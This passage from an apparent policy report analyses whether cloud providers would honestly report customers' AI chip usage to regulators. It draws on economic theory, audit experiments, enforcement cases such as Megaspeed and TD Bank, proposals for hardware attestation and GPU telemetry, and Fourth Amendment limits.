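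Repairs are the most convenient excuse because some chips in a large fleet really are broken on any given day. Suppose about 400 of the 20,000 chips are normally out of service. The regulator would surely ask why if 2,000 stopped reporting, but it might not if 500 did. Those 100 extra chips are enough to take Customer C from 700 to 800, which is over the export limit. The regulator would have to know the normal rate quite precisely to notice, and the provider keeps the repair records.

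*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using a reporting duty to assign blame. A provider should notice a violation on its own machines before an outside inspector does. If it reports the customer, the customer is probably at fault, but if it says nothing, it may be complicit. This reasoning is fairly persuasive when a customer secretly trains a huge model on thousands of chips. It is weaker for D's three accounts, because an innocent provider that hasn't discovered D is behind the shell companies will also say nothing.

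The paper lists responses to findings that remain ambiguous, ranging from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown of the cluster. It also considers partial penalties, to deter cheating providers from combining many small, ambiguous violations into a serious one. Honest providers would also face these penalties, and those with poor maintenance or a careless sales department would face the most.

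The law could avoid the question of intent by requiring a daily report from every registered chip and penalising any missing report, whether the cause is a secret customer or a failed switch. Regulators would probably have to allow for repairs, and a dishonest provider could then hide chips within that allowance. This approach would not address D, since the provider sent every report on time.

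## Do firms report honestly on their own customers?

A cloud provider that can hide a customer from a regulator still needs a reason to. In other industries, firms have often misreported when the companies they reported on paid them and nobody rechecked their work. Firms reported much more honestly when a regulator changed those conditions. Nobody has tested whether the same changes would affect cloud providers, and the evidence about them comes mostly from a few investigations, some unfinished.

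### The theory of hidden payments

Economists treat this as a problem with three parties. A principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor, who sees more of the work than the principal can, reports on it. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, asks what happens when the supervisor and the agent can make a secret deal. In compute reporting, the regulator is the principal, the provider is the supervisor and the customer is the agent.

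Tirole's main example is a workshop where a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived, so an engineer inspects a sample and reports how many were faulty. If the owner can see every payment among the three, the owner can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer the same wage whatever he reports. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the owner cuts the worker's pay when the engineer reports too many faults.

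Now suppose that the worker can pay the engineer in secret, and that a bad report would cost the worker $1,000. Any payment below $1,000 for a good report leaves both of them better off at the owner's expense. In this extreme case the owner can't get an honest report however much he pays, and would do better not to hire the engineer. The engineer becomes useful again if the owner can observe something else that depends on quality, such as returned goods, and link the engineer's pay to it.

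In Tirole's 1986 version of the model, the supervisor can conceal evidence but can't invent it. Similarly, a provider with signed chip evidence can leave out a report but can't forge one. To get the evidence, the regulator has to make revealing it worth at least as much to the provider as the customer would pay to hide it. If staying out of the report is worth $20 million to Customer C, the regulator needs a reward or an expected penalty of about $20 million.

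A regulator is worse placed than the workshop owner, because the provider's income comes from the customer. The customer can reward the provider through the rental price, without a secret payment. If C rents 800 chips and pays an extra 20 cents per chip-hour, the provider receives about $1.4 million more a year on an invoice that looks normal. Tirole also argues that long relationships help people honour secret bargains that no court would enforce, and that this is one reason organisations hire outside consultants and rotate civil servants. Large AI customers often sign contracts for several years.

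A provider and its customer can also collude before the provider has found anything to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes money to stop monitoring. A provider might stop monitoring without any explicit deal, by accepting a customer's incorporation papers and asking nothing more. It would then have no findings to conceal, and an investigator would find no false statements in its files.

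Legal scholars have approached the same problem by asking whom to punish. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considers when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor mainly profited from but could have prevented, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. He sets out four conditions:

1. Penalties on the wrongdoers alone don't deter serious misconduct.
2. The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
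3. They can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. Legal rules can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Cloud providers clearly meet the first two conditions for the November export rule. American courts largely cannot reach a parent company in Shenzhen, and the provider has a financial reason not to report the subsidiary, which is a paying customer. The third condition is doubtful, because a customer that one provider turns away can try others and needs to find only one with weak checks. Whether providers meet the fourth depends on what they have to report. Counting a customer's chips costs almost nothing, but tracing its owners through several countries is expensive and may fail.

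Kraakman also distinguishes gatekeepers, who prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate, from whistleblowers, who disclose it. A provider in a compute reporting scheme has both roles. If it refuses Customer C, it loses the revenue. If it accepts C and reports it, it may keep the revenue for a while but will find it harder to attract similar customers.

### When honesty pays

A provider that cares only about money will report honestly if:

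chance of detection × penalty + expected loss of reputation > profit from concealment

Suppose a provider would gain $100 million by concealing a customer. That is roughly a year's profit from Customer A if the provider keeps half of the revenue, since A's 12,000 chips would earn it about $210 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If the chance of detection is 20% and the provider has no reputation to lose, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter concealment.

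Reputation reduces the penalty needed. If other customers would take away business worth $200 million in profit once the concealment came out, the expected loss is 20% of that, or $40 million, and a penalty above $300 million is enough. The result depends strongly on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed with no reputation to lose | Penalty needed if detection also costs $200 million in business |
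|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 20% | $500 million | $300 million |
| 50% | $200 million | None |

The law may not allow a penalty large enough to deter false reporting. US export law limits the civil penalty for a violation to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. If the transaction is a year's rent from Customer A, the limit is about $420 million, which is too low if the chance of detection is 20%. The government also has harsher measures, including prison for individuals and a ban on buying American chips, which could be worse than any fine for a small cloud company.

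The 20% has to be the chance of detection over the whole period of concealment. If the regulator had an independent 20% chance of noticing each month, the chance over a year would be 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%, and a penalty of $107 million would be enough. But the monthly chances are unlikely to be independent. If the provider and customer have prepared matching invoices, a check that misses the concealment in January will probably miss it in December too.

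The condition also treats the provider as one person. A salesman who earns a commission on C's contract may gain from concealment even if his employer loses, and he may expect to work elsewhere by the time anyone finds out.

### Changing who pays and who checks

The best evidence that incentives affect such reports comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons of the year and sent a report to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the regulator assumed that the reports were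 unreliable and hardly reviewed them, so its chance of catching a false one was close to zero.

Factories that reported their audit fees paid about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $500, per audit. A proper audit would have cost around 40,000 rupees for the textile plants that made up most of the sample, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

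- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Independent engineers remeasured a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

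The other factories went on hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers remeasured pollution at a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory below the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously good readings. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories also polluted less, probably because they realised that the regulator would now see how much they really polluted. Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories.

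Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year). Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found that auditors reported higher pollution at factories under the new one. The difference therefore can't come from honest firms joining the new system and dishonest ones staying out.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. They think the changes depend on each other. For instance, random rechecks would do little if factories could still choose their auditors, since auditors known for leniency would keep getting hired.

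A compute regulator could not copy the whole Gujarat package, because it can't assign customers to providers at random or pay the customers' bills. Far more money is also at stake. Gujarat's auditors filed false readings to keep clients worth about $500 a year each, while Customer C, with 800 chips at $2 per chip-hour, would pay its provider about $14 million a year. But a cloud company also has data centres, lenders and other customers to lose, while an auditor in Gujarat had little beyond its licence. Neither difference shows whether cloud companies would report more or less honestly than the auditors did, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries.

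Rechecking also requires something a second party can measure. An engineer could return to the same chimney and take another sample. A regulator could likewise recount a provider's chips, but it cannot measure who owns Customer C.

### Taking the reporter out

China changed its reporting more radically, by having automatic monitors send air pollution readings directly to the central government. It had previously rewarded local governments for meeting pollution targets while relying on them to report the results, according to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports that from 2014 the new monitors revealed how much city officials had been underreporting pollution.

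In *Can technology solve the principal-agent problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after monitoring became automatic, which happened on different days in different places. Weather and traffic change too, but there is no reason to expect either to jump on the day a new monitor starts, and even less reason to expect this when the start dates vary around the country.

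Reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to breathe in) rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had shown only about 74% of the true level. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found a larger gap in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. That would fit with officials hiding the results most likely to get them into trouble, though poorer cities may also have had worse equipment. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch, so the earlier figures had probably misled the public as well as the government.

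Local officials then had a reason to interfere with the monitors. In Xi'an in 2016, environmental officials stuffed cotton into the monitors' air intakes, and a court later convicted seven people. In the coal city of Linfen, people acting for the head of the environmental bureau interfered with six national monitoring stations about a hundred times in a year, and a court convicted 16 people in 2018. Some interference required no break-in, as in Shizuishan, in the north-west, where early in 2018 a truck sprayed so much water mist near a monitor at the environmental bureau that ice covered the building.

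In all three places the monitor was genuine and could have sent its readings intact, but officials changed the air that reached it. The equivalent with AI chips would be to control the software and network around a chip, or to decide which chips the regulator can contact. Automation still improved reporting despite these cases, since the study found that reported pollution stayed higher after the switch. Blocking an intake is also riskier than writing down a lower number, because someone has to visit the monitor repeatedly and may leave evidence behind, such as cotton.

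### Intermediaries that don't look

Banks are the usual model for compute reporting, and the largest recent failure among them was mostly one of omission. In October 2024, TD Bank's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violating the law that requires banks to monitor and report suspicious payments. The Justice Department found that between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. The unmonitored payments included all domestic transfers through the main American clearing system for electronic payments and most cheques.

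Most of these payments were surely lawful. Three criminal networks moved about $670 million through the bank's accounts, which is less than 0.004% of the unmonitored total. But the bank had no systematic way to identify the unlawful payments. According to prosecutors, executives kept its budget flat while its business and risks grew, so it saved money by not monitoring them. The bank resembles the supervisor in Bac and Kucuksenel's model who stops monitoring, except that no criminal had to pay the bank not to monitor.

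Individual employees did take payments. One network deposited more than $470 million in cash and gave branch staff gift cards worth more than $57,000. American banks have to report cash deposits above $10,000 and say who made them. The bank reported the correct amounts for many of the network's deposits but left out the person who had brought in the money. A compute regulator might similarly receive a report that lists the right number of chips under the wrong name.

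Concealment can cost little when employees' interests differ from their employer's. The employees received gift cards worth about one dollar for every $8,000 deposited, while the bank paid about $3 billion in penalties and a regulator capped the growth of its American business.

The TD Bank case shows that a large intermediary with a valuable reputation, a legal duty and regular examinations can leave most of its business unmonitored for six years. It is a single case, chosen because it went badly wrong, so it doesn't show how often banks fail. A cloud provider could save money in the same way by checking its largest customers carefully and skipping resellers or anyone who rents fewer than 1,000 chips. Some of the skipped customers would be over the limit under the November rule.

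### Cloud firms under suspicion

Megaspeed, the Singapore company on NVIDIA's no-sell list, is the most prominent case in AI computing. It buys accelerators and rents them out, and had become NVIDIA's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. People have accused it of sending chips to China and of serving Chinese customers from abroad, and the evidence for the two accusations is quite different.

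In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) says that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company the next month, and the Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the statement announces no charges and doesn't identify the rules or products involved.

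On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that they now need a licence for American exports and will probably not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. Commerce did not state in the rule that any diversion took place, and Megaspeed says it complies with export controls.

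The claim that chips went to China comes mainly from reporting by The New York Times. According to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of that reporting, Megaspeed acquired almost $2 billion of NVIDIA products, and a BIS official visited its data centre in Malaysia in September 2024. Some of the hardware was still in its original boxes, and officials worried that Megaspeed would ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already reached China but had no conclusive evidence. Attestation could not have settled the matter, because chips cannot sign reports while they are still in their boxes.

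Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, could import AI chips without a permit, but since July 2025 Malaysia has required one for sending them out of the country. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that the trade ministry never gave Speedmatrix such a permit and is working with customs to find out whether any chips left. If any have left since July 2025, Speedmatrix or whoever shipped them broke Malaysian law, whatever the American investigation concludes.

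There is less dispute that Megaspeed served Chinese customers. UA.News cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and is its largest customer. This doesn't amount to concealment or show that the shipments were illegal. BIS's test for the legality of past deals is whether a restricted company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and a largest customer may use much less.

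Even Megaspeed's ownership is in dispute. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces the firm to an offshore unit created in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. In a letter, the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) called Megaspeed a spin-off of a company owned by the Chinese government. NVIDIA said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, and that its own review had found no diversion. Both accounts could be true if the owners changed after 2023. But if a senator and NVIDIA describe the company so differently, a data centre may also struggle to identify its customers' parent companies.

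The case is also an unclear test of the chip maker as a gatekeeper. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times claim that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of NVIDIA chips for eight months after NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. It is unclear whether the chips came from NVIDIA, which has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission, or through other sellers. If NVIDIA supplied them, its no-sell list allowed exceptions, and if other sellers did, its refusal to sell had little effect.

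In a separate case in Singapore, prosecutors charged three men in 2025 with misleading server companies about where equipment would end up. Lim (2025) puts the transactions at about $390 million, and Fortune (2025) reports that the inquiry began with an anonymous tip. Fortune also cites a report that NVIDIA had asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the machines they had bought. The tip, apparently from an outsider with inside knowledge, seems to have achieved more than the suppliers' own questions.

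None of this proves that a cloud company gave a regulator a false report about a tenant. That lack of proof is weak evidence of honesty, because until November 2026 cloud companies had very little to report about their tenants and so had few opportunities to lie. Physical smuggling is better documented. The Department of Justice says 17 people have been charged in six investigations involving chips it values in the billions of dollars.

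### Hyperscalers

It would be unfair to judge Amazon, Google and Microsoft by a company like Megaspeed, because hyperscalers have far more to lose, including government contracts and banks that store their data with them. They would also gain little from hiding a customer. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of about $40 billion in 2024, so a hidden customer that brought in $100 million of profit would add only about a quarter of one per cent. The same customer would add a fifth to the profit of a neocloud that makes $500 million a year. A hyperscaler would also need more employees to keep the secret.

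Hyperscalers have sometimes been careless about identifying their customers. In 2023 Microsoft paid about $3 million to settle US allegations that it had supplied software and services to people and places under sanctions. The Treasury partly blamed poor information about Microsoft's resellers' end customers. Microsoft found and reported the violations itself, but the allegations covered seven years, and outsiders cannot tell whether it missed others.

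Reputation also has a mixed record in other markets. *Intermediaries Revisited* notes that certifiers should in theory be nearly infallible, because their business depends on trust, yet critics have repeatedly accused even the most established ones of laxity and collusion. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies with long-standing reputations misjudged many securities whose issuers were paying them. Reputation deters dishonesty best when customers would leave a firm over it. But a hyperscaler's customers might not mind if it had understated another customer's computing power to the government, and some might prefer a provider that tells the government little.

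The largest AI developers are a special problem because hyperscalers depend on them for revenue and own parts of them. In October 2025, Microsoft said that it held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at about $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its contracted future commercial revenue. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which rents computing power from both.

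If an honest report delayed one of OpenAI's training runs and reduced the value of Microsoft's stake in the company by 1%, Microsoft would lose $1.35 billion, not counting any lost rent. If Microsoft had a 20% chance of being caught misreporting and its reputation would not suffer, the penalty would have to exceed $6.75 billion, more than twice what TD Bank paid, to make honesty the better choice. No one has shown that Microsoft or any other hyperscaler has misreported a developer's computing power. But Microsoft's stake gives it a direct interest in the outcome of the report, and even Gujarat's auditors had no such interest in the factories they audited. Google also trains its own models on its own chips, so it would be reporting on itself for those models.

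Neoclouds can depend even more heavily on one customer. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, disclosed before its 2025 stock market listing that Microsoft had provided 62% of its revenue in 2024. A provider in that position would risk losing most of its revenue if it offended its main customer, although a customer as large as Microsoft is also less likely to need a provider to help hide its computing.

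The US government could blacklist a small provider such as Megaspeed without much harm to anyone else, but cutting Microsoft or Amazon off from American chips would disrupt hospitals, banks and the government's own agencies, so that threat would not be credible. The government would have to rely on fines instead, and only very large fines would matter to companies of that size.

The risk of a false report therefore depends on what the regulator wants to know. A hyperscaler has little reason to hide a Chinese tenant with 800 chips, but potentially a strong reason to understate a training run by a developer in which it holds shares. Many neoclouds have the opposite incentives. The November rule's exemption for American-owned firms is reasonable for export control. A similar exemption for hyperscalers in a rule about frontier training would relax checks on the companies with the most to gain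 from a false report.

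## Can evidence go straight from the chip to the regulator?

A regulator that doubts its cloud providers could ask for evidence directly from the chips. This would partly work, because a signed report can cross a provider's network without the provider reading or changing it, but the provider can still refuse to carry it. Most of the hardware that would further reduce the provider's control has only been proposed, and even the best of it wouldn't reveal who the customer is, which only the provider knows.

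### The path from the chip

An accelerator normally has no network connection of its own. A report signed by one of Customer C's H100s passes through the server's main processor, the server's network card, and the provider's switches to reach the internet. (Intel's Gaudi accelerators have network ports on the chip, but those ports still connect to the provider's switches.) The route counts as direct because encryption stops the provider from reading the report, and the chip's signature and the regulator's nonce stop the provider from altering or replaying it.

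Encrypting today's evidence hides very little from the provider, which owns the chip and already knows its identity and firmware. The provider can get nearly the same report by sending the chip its own nonce. Encryption becomes useful when the report also contains information about the customer's work that the provider shouldn't see. But the report then has to be encrypted somewhere the provider can't look. This rules out a program on an ordinary server, because the server holds the report in readable form before the program encrypts it.

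The provider can still drop the report, delay it for a day, or block the incoming nonce so that the chip never receives a request. The regulator can't distinguish this interference from a fault such as a broken network switch.

### A rule for silence

The regulator therefore has to decide in advance what to conclude when a chip doesn't report. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any accelerator that misses one. The rule is meant to detect physical tampering, but it would work equally well for blocked reports.

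Investigation alone would be a weak response, because chips fall silent for ordinary reasons. In the example fleet, about 400 of the 20,000 are out of service on a normal day. A stricter regulator could presume that a silent chip was computing at full speed. Suppose a failed switch silences the whole fleet for six hours:

20,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 21,600 seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 operations

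That is less than 5% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the presumption does little harm to an honest provider. If the provider instead blocks reports from 2,000 chips for 90 days, the presumption adds about 1.6 × 10^25 operations to its account. This is more than the chips could have performed, so the provider gains nothing by blocking the reports.

Repairs undermine this result. With 400 chips always out of service, the presumption would count about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a year that nobody performed. The regulator would have to exempt broken chips, perhaps only if the provider sends them to the maker or shows them to an inspector.

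The strictest rule would make the chip's operation depend on the reports. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the maker or a regulator, either of which could withhold it until satisfactory evidence arrives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a hardware version with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block counts down a usage allowance until it receives a new licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.

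Chips that stopped reporting would then soon stop computing. But a failure at the regulator could stop every AI chip in the country, including chips that run a hospital's software. Foreign buyers also may not want chips that another government can switch off.

### Where the reporting component could sit

The quickest option is to run a software agent on the server's main processor, as NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already does, although its agent reports to NVIDIA. The provider can stop or alter the agent. Running it in a confidential virtual machine could protect it from alteration, within the limits that cloud companies' own firmware imposes. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use similar hardware protections to produce credible records of how a developer trained a model. They point out that a developer can still avoid the record by running different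 software.

Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff monitor or restart the machine even when its main processor is off. It works regardless of what software the customer has installed. This would help with Customer A's bare-metal servers, where A controls the main processor and could tamper with an agent. In some newer servers the controller is on a replaceable module built to an industry standard, and Petrie and Aarne think a version designed for verification could replace it fairly easily. The module can already read a server's power use. But it isn't on the main data path to and from the accelerators, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

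The network card is on that path. A modern card can process up to 800 gigabits a second, has its own processors and encryption hardware, and can read an accelerator's memory. It can also detect which servers exchange data with each other, so it could report on clusters, which no single accelerator can do. It would miss traffic among the eight accelerators inside one server, though that matters little for a cluster of thousands. Amazon already uses a card of its own design to separate customers' virtual machines from each other, which is a useful precedent. But large providers like Amazon have built their networks around their own cards, and Petrie and Aarne concede that replacing them would be costly.

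Their own proposal goes further and adds a dedicated security module, the Guarantee Processor, inside a Secure Enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the Guarantee Processor. It could then check a claim about the work itself, such as whether a training run stayed below 10^26 operations, and sign a certificate without disclosing the model or the data.

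Data leaving the enclosure would need encryption, which takes some computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic with neighbouring accelerators would take the equivalent of about 3% of its capacity, and encrypting the slower link to the wider network about 0.5%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, treats the overhead of checking everything that passes in and out as an open engineering question.

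With Petrie and Aarne's module, the Guarantee Processor would give its certificate to the chip's owner, who could choose whether to use it as proof. This is the passport pattern, and it would become direct reporting only if a law required certificates on a schedule and set consequences for missing ones.

| Reporting component | What exists | What the provider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the host | In use, reporting to NVIDIA | Stop it, alter it or block its reports |
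| Management controller | The hardware, but reporting to a regulator is only proposed | Feed it false readings or block its reports |
| Modified network card | The cards, but the modification is only proposed | Block its reports |
| Guarantee Processor in an enclosure | A prototype that measures power | Block its reports, unless the accelerator needs permission to run |

Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027. That now looks unachievable, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed it in April 2026 among the mechanisms that need research and development. If chip makers built the module into the accelerator, Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply a wait of 3.7 to 7.9 years, with one to four years spent changing the designs and the rest spent waiting for older chips to become useless for frontier work. A maker that began today would finish between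 2030 and 2034. Adding a module to existing servers would be faster, but would make it easier for an attacker to separate the module from the accelerator.

### A million chips

The volume of data is not a serious obstacle. If one million chips each report once an hour:

1,000,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 280 reports a second

If the regulator received a million reports an hour, each 10 kilobytes with its certificates, it would take in about 2.8 megabytes a second and store about 88 terabytes a year, which would fit in a single rack of disks. Verifying a report takes up to six signature checks, one for the report and five for the certificates. That comes to about 1,700 checks a second, which one ordinary server could handle. The regulator would only have to spread its nonces over the hour so that the reports don't all arrive at once.

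The register of chips would be harder to keep accurate, because chips change hands after they leave NVIDIA. If one chip in twenty is sold, moved or scrapped each year, the register would need about 140 corrections a day, and the regulator would depend on owners to report the changes.

The regulator also needs reference values for every firmware version from every chip maker before the firmware is in use. If a provider updates 20,000 sound chips before the new values arrive, those chips will fail verification. Someone has to decide when an old version has become too vulnerable to accept.

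Most of the staff would probably investigate chips that have stopped reporting. If 2% of the million chips are out of service at any time, as in the example fleet, 20,000 are not reporting. If a typical outage lasts ten days, another 2,000 stop reporting every day. At 50 cases per analyst per day, keeping up would take 40 analysts. Grouping these chips by building would reduce the work considerably, because one failed switch may account for hundreds of them.

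Finally, the regulator would have to protect what it collects. A foreign intelligence service could use a database with the identity, owner and firmware version of a million AI chips to learn where a country's AI capacity is and which machines have known weaknesses. An intruder who could edit the database might also mark hidden chips as present. Under provider-mediated reporting, much of this information stays with separate companies, so a single break-in exposes less of it. The regulator could limit the damage by keeping only pass or fail results, but it could not then re-examine old evidence.

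### Measuring a machine that nobody trusts

All the designs so far depend on some component the regulator can trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an outsider could learn if neither the server nor the GPU were trustworthy. It proposes giving the GPU a task and timing the answer, which comes late if the GPU is busy with something else.

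They built four kinds of task:

- a search for an input whose hash falls below a target, which occupies many parts of the GPU at once
- a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so that extra hardware can't shorten it
- multiplications of large matrices, which use the same circuits as AI models
- a memory test, in which the GPU has to hash a large block of random data that it received earlier

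Monfared and colleagues ran the first two tests on an NVIDIA T4, a small, older GPU, and the other two on an H100. Running language models at the same time slowed the answers, and in the hash and matrix tests larger models slowed them more. The memory test gave the clearest result. The researchers placed 60 GB of random data in the H100's 80 GB of memory. When they moved the data to the server's memory, the answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer.

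A rough calculation shows why. Petrie and Aarne put an H100's connection to its own memory at about 3,000 GB a second and its connection to the rest of the server at 128 GB a second:

60 ÷ 3,000 = 0.02 seconds

60 ÷ 128 ≈ 0.47 seconds

The gap is large enough to measure from far away. Light in a fibre takes about 200 milliseconds to travel to the other side of the world and back, so distance alone wouldn't cause a 350-millisecond delay, although a congested network might.

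For a regulator, this test is most useful for checking that chips are idle. A 72-billion-parameter model was too large to share the H100's memory with the random data, so it pushed some of the data out and made the answer late. If the provider declares 1,300 chips as spares, the regulator could therefore fill their memories with random data and challenge them at unpredictable times. A chip that answers promptly has little room for a large model. The test barely affected power use or the speed of other work, while the three timing tasks, which ran continuously, noticeably increased power use and slowed language models. But the test occupies the chip's memory, so a customer who has paid for the whole chip would object.

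Monfared and colleagues can identify a GPU's model from tiny differences in its arithmetic, but they can't tell one H100 from another. A provider could therefore use an idle H100 to respond in place of a busy one. But if the regulator gives every chip different random data, an idle H100 has room for only one chip's data, so the provider needs one idle H100 for every chip it hides.

More importantly, the study doesn't measure error rates. If 1% of honest answers came late, a single round of challenges to the 1,300 spares would produce 13 false alarms. At a rate of 0.01%, there would usually be none. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indicators rather than proof, and don't settle how a determined cheat would adapt. The challenge also still has to reach the GPU through software on the server, so the provider can block this test like any other.

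### The provider has the chips

The provider has physical possession of the chips, and no message format can remove that advantage. Researchers have used cheap physical tampering to extract signing keys from some processors, which would let a provider forge those processors' reports. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA puts advanced physical attacks outside the scope of its protections.

This is a strong objection to trusting signatures, but it carries little weight against direct reporting in particular, because the same forged report would deceive a regulator that received it through the provider or the chip maker. Each H100 also has its own key, so a provider that wanted to hide 2,000 chips would have to tamper with every one of them.

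That makes inspection effective, provided tampering leaves marks. Suppose a provider has opened 2,000 of its 20,000 accelerators, and an inspector examines 50 at random. The chance that all 50 are untouched is:

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

If the provider has opened only 20 chips, the inspector will probably miss them, but so few are of little use for a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for this tamper-evident standard and compares it to nuclear verification, where inspectors have to detect cheating but don't have to make it impossible. Petrie and Aarne likewise suggest seals and constant video, and note that data centres usually have the cameras already.

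Petrie and Aarne would like some enclosures to also permanently disable an accelerator that someone has opened. This would matter for promises about the future, since an owner could otherwise remove the module and keep using the accelerator. Four products, from IBM and Private Machines, have the highest rating in the main US certification scheme for such protection, and nobody has publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

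AI accelerators are also much harder to seal than those products. An NVIDIA B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave through the enclosure. Chips also fail, and opening a server to repair it would break the seal. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, about a third of sealed eight-accelerator servers would contain a failed one by the end of the year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the server can keep running after a few failures.

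### What the state would learn

Direct reporting would also send the government a lot of information about customers who have done nothing to attract its attention. Customer B only serves finished models to the public, but its 6,000 chips would send 4.3 million hourly reports in a thirty-day month. Today, those reports would contain little beyond chip identities and firmware. If later chips also reported utilisation, the government could see when B's service is busy, or when an AI developer begins a large training run. The government would need the provider's records to link chips to customers, but any useful scheme will require those anyway.

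Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, examines how far the US Constitution would let the government demand such information from providers. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but under the "third-party doctrine" they generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the numbers a caller dials, which the telephone company records for its own business. Lu concludes that the doctrine probably also covers invoices, usage logs and records of allocated hardware, while encrypted models and training data remain protected.

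This argument is much weaker for direct reporting, because it depends on the provider already having the information for its own purposes. If a component near the chip encrypts a utilisation reading so that only the government can read it, the customer has arguably never given that reading to the provider. Lu also discusses whether a provider that monitors customers on government orders becomes an agent of the government, which would make the Fourth Amendment apply to it. The Fourth Amendment clearly applies when the government collects the readings itself.

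The doctrine has since narrowed. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conducted a search when they obtained a suspect's phone location history from Google, even though Google was storing it. The court distinguished such data from telephone numbers and bank records, partly because they are so revealing and partly because users don't really "share" them with Google. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) read this as a two-part test of how sensitive the data are and whether the person handed them over for the company's own use.

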